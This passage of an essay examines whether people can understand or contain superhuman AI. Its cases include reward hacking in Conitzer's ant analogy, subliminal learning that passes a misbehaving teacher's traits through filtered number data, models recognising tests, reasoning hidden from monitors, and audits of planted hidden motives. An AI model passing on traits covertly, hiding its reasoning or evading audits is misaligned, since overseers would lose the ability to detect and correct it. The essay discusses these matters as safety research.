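People can also check many results without understanding how anyone reached them. Someone given two prime factors of a large number can multiply them, and the tenth-century householder can feel whether the room is cooler. But a check covers only what somebody thought to check. Around 1930, manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because they cooled well and were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British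 scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Engineers had understood how the refrigerators worked for decades without knowing about this effect.

The argument's conclusion follows even without strong uncontainability. The companies that used donotreply.com also had an incomplete list of threats, though no unknown physics was involved. A sceptic who thinks that people already know all the relevant laws of nature should therefore still accept that a list of threats will have gaps. An incomplete list can still help against the threats on it, just as a lock keeps out burglars who try the door.

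MIRI recommends relying on fewer assumptions instead of trying to imagine more attacks. For example, a computer can store only the output of a one-way function for each password. It can check a password by running the function again, but someone who steals the file can't feasibly work back to a well-chosen password. This is true however the file is stolen, even if nobody has thought of the method. By contrast, if a programmer encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key, then encrypts that key and hides a second one, an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly may get all the keys. Storing only the function's output still assumes that the function really is one-way and that the attacker can't read the password while the user is typing it.

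Yudkowsky proposes that an AI system should use only methods its operators have approved, and should wait for permission before using any new ability it discovers. This would help with options nobody had listed, because they would be forbidden by default. It works less well against a strongly uncontainable agent, because operators might see a harmful plan and approve it without expecting it to do anything. Approving only methods they understood would be safer, but they would lose the benefit of all the others.

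### Ants with human helpers

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer examines what people would lose. Nobody can give an example of an option that people could never have dreamed of, so he imagines humans who serve the interests of ants, as the ants understand those interests, and writes short memoirs for these humans. He doesn't ask how the ants arranged this.

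In one memoir, the humans greatly enjoy spearing anteaters that threaten ant colonies. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, then release the animals right beside the ants so that they can spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants would prefer to have no humans at all if they understood what was happening, but nobody can explain the farms to them.

AI researchers call this problem reward hacking, in which a system does what earns it a reward instead of what its designers wanted. Conitzer observes that in the usual stories, such as the one about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, people could have seen the disaster coming. The ants, by contrast, could not foresee the farms and can't understand them afterwards. He thinks people might be in the same position with a superintelligence and "never know, or even be able to know, what hit us". The ants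 can tell what is eating them because they meet the anteater, but they don't know why there are so many anteaters, much as a mouse may hear the householder but have no idea of the farm.

Other memoirs describe a fungus that kills whole colonies. Humans who do only the jobs that ants can understand, such as building bridges and fighting predators, never learn about infection and can't help. Humans who are also free to study, but may still do only those jobs, identify the fungus, and the ants die anyway. Humans who may only give advice can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain a disease to them. Another group may act on what they have learned, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse.

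That last rule is close to Yudkowsky's proposal in its strictest form. Conitzer doubts it would even be safe, because humans who are allowed to lead ants about might take them towards an anteater for the satisfaction of killing it. Removing the rule brings other problems. In the final memoir, a council of humans tries to work out whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer suspects the question has no answer, since an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

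He concludes that it would be difficult to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it wanted to follow them, because its options would not fit human concepts well. Instructing it very well might require answers to all the main problems of philosophy. He doesn't consider the task hopeless, and points out that computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems they can't solve exactly.

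The analogy assumes that people would compare to a superintelligence roughly as ants compare to people. Conitzer considers the alternative that a superintelligence would know each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasons with enough effort and help. He finds this alternative unlikely because humans appeared so recently, and because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. One could object to the second reason, as Vlerick and Boudry do to McGinn, that people can have a true theory without grasping it intuitively.

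Unlike ants, people can also ask about consequences. An ant that could ask "Will more of us die?" and get an honest answer would learn what it most needed to know about the farms without knowing what a farm is. Such questions would not cover effects on things the ant had no concept of, and they would help only if the answers were honest. But people could use them to reject some options they did not understand.

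### Explanations too complicated to follow

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) made an early attempt to prove that advanced AI systems would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations.

His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation would list all the facts and their weights, but the applicant would learn very little from it. A short explanation might include only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the result.

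Yampolskiy adds a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some decisions will therefore have no exact explanation shorter than the full calculation. He also treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was right, as when a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Other proofs might be too long for anyone to read.

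These arguments depend on his demand that an explanation be 100 per cent accurate and complete. A bank could tell an applicant that earning £5,000 more would have changed its decision. That explanation is short, exact and useful, even though it leaves out nearly everything in the network. The counting argument is also about strings in general, but a system that makes good decisions presumably relies on patterns, and patterns make shorter descriptions possible.

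He also suggests that any idea requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of human reach, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people with one another. On the usual scale, fewer than one person in 10²³ would score 250, so the number doesn't correspond to any known level of difficulty.

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to derive a limit from physics. On this account, a mind can grasp a change in the world as a single meaningful step only if

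K(next state | present state, action) ≤ B

K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the next state given the present state and the action taken. B is the highest complexity the mind can handle, and the changes within that limit make up its "intelligence horizon". Erasing a bit of information releases at least a minimum amount of heat, so Li calculates B from the power available to the mind. A superintelligence with far more power could directly understand changes that people could only observe.

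Li's main example is a move that experts at first took for a mistake, played by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Li concludes that people can check that such a system has won but can't know why its moves were good. We need evidence rather than thermodynamics to tell whether players later worked out the reasons for surprising moves.

The formula doesn't support the conclusion in any case. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which at body temperature gives a limit of around 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Storing GPT-3 at 16 bits per parameter takes less than 3 × 10¹² bits, and AlphaGo's networks were much smaller. By this measure, a person should be able to take in all of AlphaGo in a tiny fraction of a second. K also doesn't count running time, so a short program that searches for a century can still count as simple. The limits that stop people from following a long calculation,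 such as memory and attention, are much tighter than the one Li derives.

### Understanding a mind that surprises people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people could in principle understand intelligence, though they are nowhere near doing so. Yudkowsky might seem likely to hold the opposite view, that a superintelligence would be beyond human understanding, because he introduced the idea of strong uncontainability.

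Their first reason is that scientists have often been wrong to call something unknowable. As late as 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that living things depended on a "vital principle" beyond ordinary physics and chemistry. Like the successes Boudry and colleagues list, such cases can't rule out permanent limits.

A stronger reason is that intelligence has regularities. Much the same genes gave people the brains to chip hand axes and to invent nuclear reactors, which would be very hard to explain if every task needed its own kind of thinking. Soares and Yudkowsky also mention people with amnesia who tell the same joke in the same words each time they meet a nurse, which suggests that some stable process in the brain produces it. Researchers have already made some progress. Solomonoff, for example, defined what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

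They accept that a particular system may be much harder to understand than intelligence in general. A language model such as ChatGPT could have thousands of separate mechanisms behind one habit, and scientists might still not understand it after decades of study. They also say that their warning about superintelligence doesn't depend on whether people could understand such a machine, because it could kill everyone either way. Understanding matters more for whether people could one day learn to build one safely.

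One can consistently believe both that people can understand intelligence and that a superintelligence's methods would surprise them. Soares and Yudkowsky compare understanding intelligence to understanding fire. Scientists know what fire is and how to start, control and stop it, but they may never be able to tell which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away.

Deep Blue shows that people can fully understand how a mind, or at least a chess program, works without being able to predict what it will do. Its programmers wrote the code, so they could explain how it searched through possible moves and scored each position. They could also predict the effects of changing it. If they had set a queen's value below a pawn's, it would have given its queens away. But they could not have told Kasparov its next move. By contrast, when Good declined to guess the principles of machines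 that nobody had designed yet, he knew neither how they would work nor what they would do.

The air conditioner can surprise people in a way that a chess move can't. Chess players know all the rules, so with enough time they could work out everything a surprising move depends on. When a plan relies on unknown physics, studying how the planner thinks may not reveal that physics. A tenth-century scholar could have known exactly how engineers reason, test and correct their mistakes without knowing that a fluid could boil in a cool room and condense in the heat outside.

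## Evidence from AI systems about gaps that closed and gaps that remain

Researchers can't give a tenth-century householder an air conditioner and see how long they take to understand it, but they have begun to measure how far people can catch up with machines that do things people can't. Most of these machines are better than people at one narrow task, so they aren't necessarily more capable overall.

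### X-rays and retinas

Radiologists have studied chest X-rays for over a century, and most assumed that a patient's race was almost impossible to tell from one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections.

They scored the networks by AUC. When a network compares a randomly chosen X-ray from a Black patient with one from a patient who isn't Black, the AUC is the probability that it rates the first as more likely to show a Black patient. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on the other two collections.

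Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows, made almost no difference. A ninth of the image usually worked nearly as well as the whole. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, the radiologists among them could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray, but the networks still did well. The team never isolated a feature that explained the result.

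People had therefore detected something in the images that they could not identify, and it may not be a single thing. Race is a social category, and a network could combine many small differences in people's bodies, their lives and the way hospitals photograph them.

Later work supports this for some images. In 2024 William Lotter reported that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays affected networks' predictions of race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on heart ultrasound videos. They predicted age and sex accurately, even at other hospitals, but predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well to other hospitals. The networks seemed to infer race by predicting other characteristics that differed between the groups.

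This explanation doesn't easily fit chest X-rays, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks also worked on images from other hospitals and stayed accurate on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. However, one of the team's results does lend it some support. When they trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common in every group, its AUC fell to 0.75, although a smaller set of training images might also have contributed.

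In 2018 a team led by Ryan Poplin reported that a network could tell men from women in photographs of the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had replicated this. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* later described a network that came close, with an AUC of 0.93 after training on 84,743 photographs. It correctly classified 78.6 per cent of 252 photographs from an outside eye clinic. Eye doctors knew of no visible difference that would let them do the same.

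Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for the difference between male and female eyes by using a neural network as a source of ideas. They trained the network on 4,746 photographs and used software to highlight the parts of each image that most affected the network's answer. Other software altered a photograph until the network rated it more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

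The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400 photographs. The vessels in men's eyes are longer, have more branches and more branching points, and cover more of the upper quarter nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc is also darker in men.

Twenty-six ophthalmologists then looked at 100 pairs of photographs and tried to pick the man's eye in each. They were right 51.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance or than 31 people who had never studied a retina. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the new signs and 50 practice pairs with answers, the ophthalmologists took the test again and did far better. Their standardised gain was 2.63, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

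Part of this gap closed in a quarter of an hour. This required no new concept, since anyone who had thought to compare vessel lengths in men and women could have done so decades earlier. But the doctors learned only what to look for. Nobody has explained why men's vessels are longer. The tests also show only that the five differences exist, not that the network relies on them. Delavari and colleagues' network was fairly weak, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of new photographs, so the better networks may be using something else as well.

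### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Delavari and colleagues had to work out for themselves what the network might have detected. In chess, researchers have tried to extract the knowledge more directly. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned things about chess that people didn't know, and whether people could learn them.

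The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept it only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games between people.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. With only four players, it is hard to rule out that some of the gain came from practice or from later positions that were easier for them.

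Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people know, but that people can learn it. Their result supports this for the concepts they taught to grandmasters. But they had already discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples. If AlphaZero also has concepts that are very hard to teach, this filter would have tended to remove them before a grandmaster saw them.

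The study also measured whether players found the right moves, not whether they understood them. Like Good's swimmer, a grandmaster might develop a feeling for a type of position without being able to say what makes a move good. Still, these players can now find some of the machine's moves, which is more than one would expect from Li's argument about AlphaGo.

### A proof that came before its explanation

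On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the hypothesis as a statement about how prime numbers are spread out. They look irregular, but their distribution stays close to the expected pattern. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis, and none of these now depend on an unproven assumption.

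The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed it by the next day. Several separate checking programs also accepted it, so a bug in one of them could not explain the result.

Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument in ordinary language. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he first said such a paper would run to 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the true figure was 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the situation: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

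Mathematicians were much like someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon causes the tides. They could run the checks themselves, which gave them better evidence than any source's word. They still lacked the explanation but, unlike the mouse, knew exactly which one they were missing.

They soon had an outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and three main steps.

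1. Take certain sums over the prime numbers up to x and subtract their expected values. Combinations of these sums stay below about x to the power of ½ + 9ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The proof shows this for every x between some number Y and Y to the power of 3/2, and it can find such a range however large Y has to be.
2. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about a function that Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859, that all its important zeros lie on a particular line. A zero to the right of the line would make the sums break the limit somewhere in a late enough range. So there are none to the right.
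3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. One on the left would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third steps use methods that mathematicians understand well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses known tools from number theory but links them in chains about √x steps long, or about a thousand steps when x is a million.

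A much shorter version of the proof appeared within a week. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes how people tried to trim the original. Only 6.6 per cent of it was the final argument. The rest built the tools that argument needed, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Software that deleted every unused line could remove only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed proof never compiled. Then Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, rewrote the whole proof with colleagues and Claude. The new version had about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and an ordinary computer could check it in an hour or two.

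Jay estimates that this would come to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but that estimate relies on Alpöge's joke. Using 60,000 pages for the original instead gives about 310 pages, though such compact code might need more explanation per line. If each line counts as a statement, the first version exceeded Good's lifetime limit of ten million statements, and the second is well within it. The length of the first proof found is therefore a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be.

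A longer proof can be easier to follow than the shortest one. Sernau's team also released a version of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the shortest, with a clearer structure and far more notes for human readers. Only one of the original's 175,000 files had comments, so its documentation was easy to improve on, but the longer version is probably the best starting point for most people.

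Even with the shorter code, mathematicians did not fully understand the proof. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute will not pay its prize for the problem until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Landymore mentions another mathematician who had spent more than a decade on the hypothesis and released a human-written argument of under 1,000 pages after Alpöge's announcement. If that argument is right, people might understand why the hypothesis is true without reading Claude's proof.

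Two months earlier, 25 Fields Medal winners had declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The mathematician Terence Tao makes a related proposal in a lecture that McBurnett quotes. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining the proof and eventually finding the result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

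The Riemann proof supports the medallists' distinction, since computers verified it before anyone could explain it. It also suggests that understanding need not lag far behind, because Claude helped with the rewriting as well as the proof. Boudry and colleagues would count Claude among the tools that extend human minds. It is still unclear whether most mathematicians will be able to follow the first step a year from now.

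### Owls in a list of numbers

In these cases people are trying to learn what a machine has found, but a machine can also be in the mouse's position. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a language model can pick up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with something, such as cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a student model on the resulting numbers. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, even though the numbers contain no reference to cats.

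In one of the original experiments, the teacher had a preference for owls. After training, the student chose the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent before. Harmful traits could pass in the same way. Researchers trained a teacher to misbehave, had it produce numbers, and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, while students of a normal teacher almost never did.

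The student picks up the teacher's preference, but nothing suggests that it detects where the preference came from. When Cloud and colleagues asked models to look for the trait in the numbers, the models could not find it reliably. Models that read the numbers in a prompt, without training on them, did not pick up the trait. A person checking the data would see harmless numbers and have no reason to expect an effect, which makes this a small real example of what Yudkowsky means by strong uncontainability.

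The trait mostly failed to pass when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short derivation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both begin with the same internal weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount t. A table of numbers J converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs, so the teacher's outputs change by Jt. A student learning to copy those outputs changes its own weights by

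s = r × Jᵀ(Jt)

Here r is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the two changes, multiply them together entry by entry and add up the results:

s · t = r × |Jt|² ≥ 0

A positive total means that the two changes point in broadly the same direction. A square can't be negative, so the student's step never moves it away from the teacher, whether the outputs are numbers, essays on owls or anything else. A student that starts from different weights than the teacher has a different J, so the argument fails. The derivation covers only one small step and doesn't predict how much of a particular trait the student will pick up.

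Later experiments have identified some of what carries the trait. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends mostly on a few places in the data where a teacher with a different preference would have written a different number. Leaving these places out of training mostly stopped the transfer, as did fairly small changes such as rewording the prompts.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, an efficient training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. If so, it should be less of a concern where developers adjust all the weights. But the paper concentrates on models whose weights are public, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. They also found a similar effect in a small network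 for recognising handwritten digits, which they trained without LoRA. LoRA may therefore explain the effect in many language models, but not in every case.

Outsiders may be able to detect what the student can't. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each artificial neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had added, and subliminal learning was one of the test cases. The method needs a copy of the model from before retraining, which a student looking only at its numbers doesn't have.

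Models can be aware of what lies behind their inputs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that models sometimes recognise that a situation is a test.

### Translating a machine's activity into words

Language models are unusual among processes that people don't understand, because researchers can look at every number in them. For years the interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies how models work, aimed to break the whole mechanism into parts and explain how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team was changing its priorities, because a full account had proved difficult and translating the model's internal activity into text was turning out to be easier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a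 similar move away from complete explanations at Google DeepMind in 2025.

Lindsey also gives a practical reason for hurrying. People have been able to follow much of a model's thinking because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The gap between what a model thinks and what people can read of it was therefore widening at the end of 2026.

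The translation method records a list of numbers from inside a model while it processes text. One copy of the model turns this list into a written explanation, and a second copy estimates the original numbers from the explanation alone. Researchers train both copies together and reward them when the estimate is close. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a model completing a rhyming couplet. The explanation mentioned "rabbit" before the model reached the end of the line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

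Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true explanations. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a sentence about rabbits stood for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly favours readable or faithful text, but find that the explanations become more informative as training goes on. Some explanations are plainly wrong, including one that quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

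The method has already helped find a hidden cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. People could see that something was wrong, but nobody knew why until the translations helped researchers trace the behavior to particular training data.

Anthropic also tested the method with a game in which an AI auditor had to work out a model's hidden motive without seeing the data used to implant it. Researchers had trained the model to have a single motive that produced dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the translations and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools.

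Some researchers are more optimistic about a full account than Lindsey. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the evidence from a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers had concluded from it that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer made sense, but 99 to 100 per cent do after a few ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata now thinks that people can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise find that neurons in language models are easy to describe briefly and behave predictably.

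These findings are encouraging, but researchers could understand most of a model's neurons and still not understand the model, just as someone could know the job of everyone in a city and still be unable to explain a bread shortage. To understand a decision the way the car mechanic understands an engine, researchers would need to know which neurons mattered to it and what would have happened if their activity had been different. For a large model, that explanation could still be very long.

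### Gaps that nobody has noticed

Most of these gaps narrowed once people worked on them. Ophthalmologists learned the signs in the retina from a short lesson, grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, and the Riemann proof shrank to a readable length. But we can't conclude from these cases that people can close most gaps with enough effort, because the list includes only gaps that somebody noticed.

The medical studies show how this selection works. Gichoya and colleagues could train a network to predict race only because hospitals record it. Delavari and colleagues chose sex partly because nearly every collection of medical images records patients' sex. If retinas also showed signs of a disease that no doctor had described, there would be no labels to train on. A program could still sort the photographs into groups without labels, but somebody would have to realise that one of the groups meant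 something. Similarly, nobody could have listed the symmetry that weakened HAWK as a gap in human knowledge until Claude exploited it.

If we assume that people never close a gap they haven't noticed, then

share of all gaps closed = share noticed × share of noticed gaps closed

Suppose people close three quarters of the gaps they notice. If they notice 90 per cent of all gaps, they close about two thirds of the total. If they notice 1 per cent, they close fewer than one in a hundred. The successes described here provide some evidence about how often people close the gaps they notice, but almost none about what share of all gaps they notice.

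A partial remedy is a method that ecologists use to count fish and software engineers use to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Suppose two teams search the same program independently. One finds 20 bugs and the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25 different bugs, so about five remain.

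Researchers could use the same method on people and AI systems that look for patterns in the same data. But the estimate covers only what the searchers have a reasonable chance of finding. Bugs that neither team could find would not appear on either list, so the estimate would be the same however many of them there were.

Researchers can also get round the problem by planting secrets in a model, because then somebody knows what the observer has missed, as people do with the mouse. Anthropic's auditor failed at least 85 per cent of the time even with the best method. That record is much worse than the list of successes, and the auditor had an advantage that the mouse lacks, since it started with the information that there was a motive to find. A harder test would include ordinary models and require the auditor to identify which ones had a hidden motive. Even then, researchers could plant only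 the kinds of secret they could think of.
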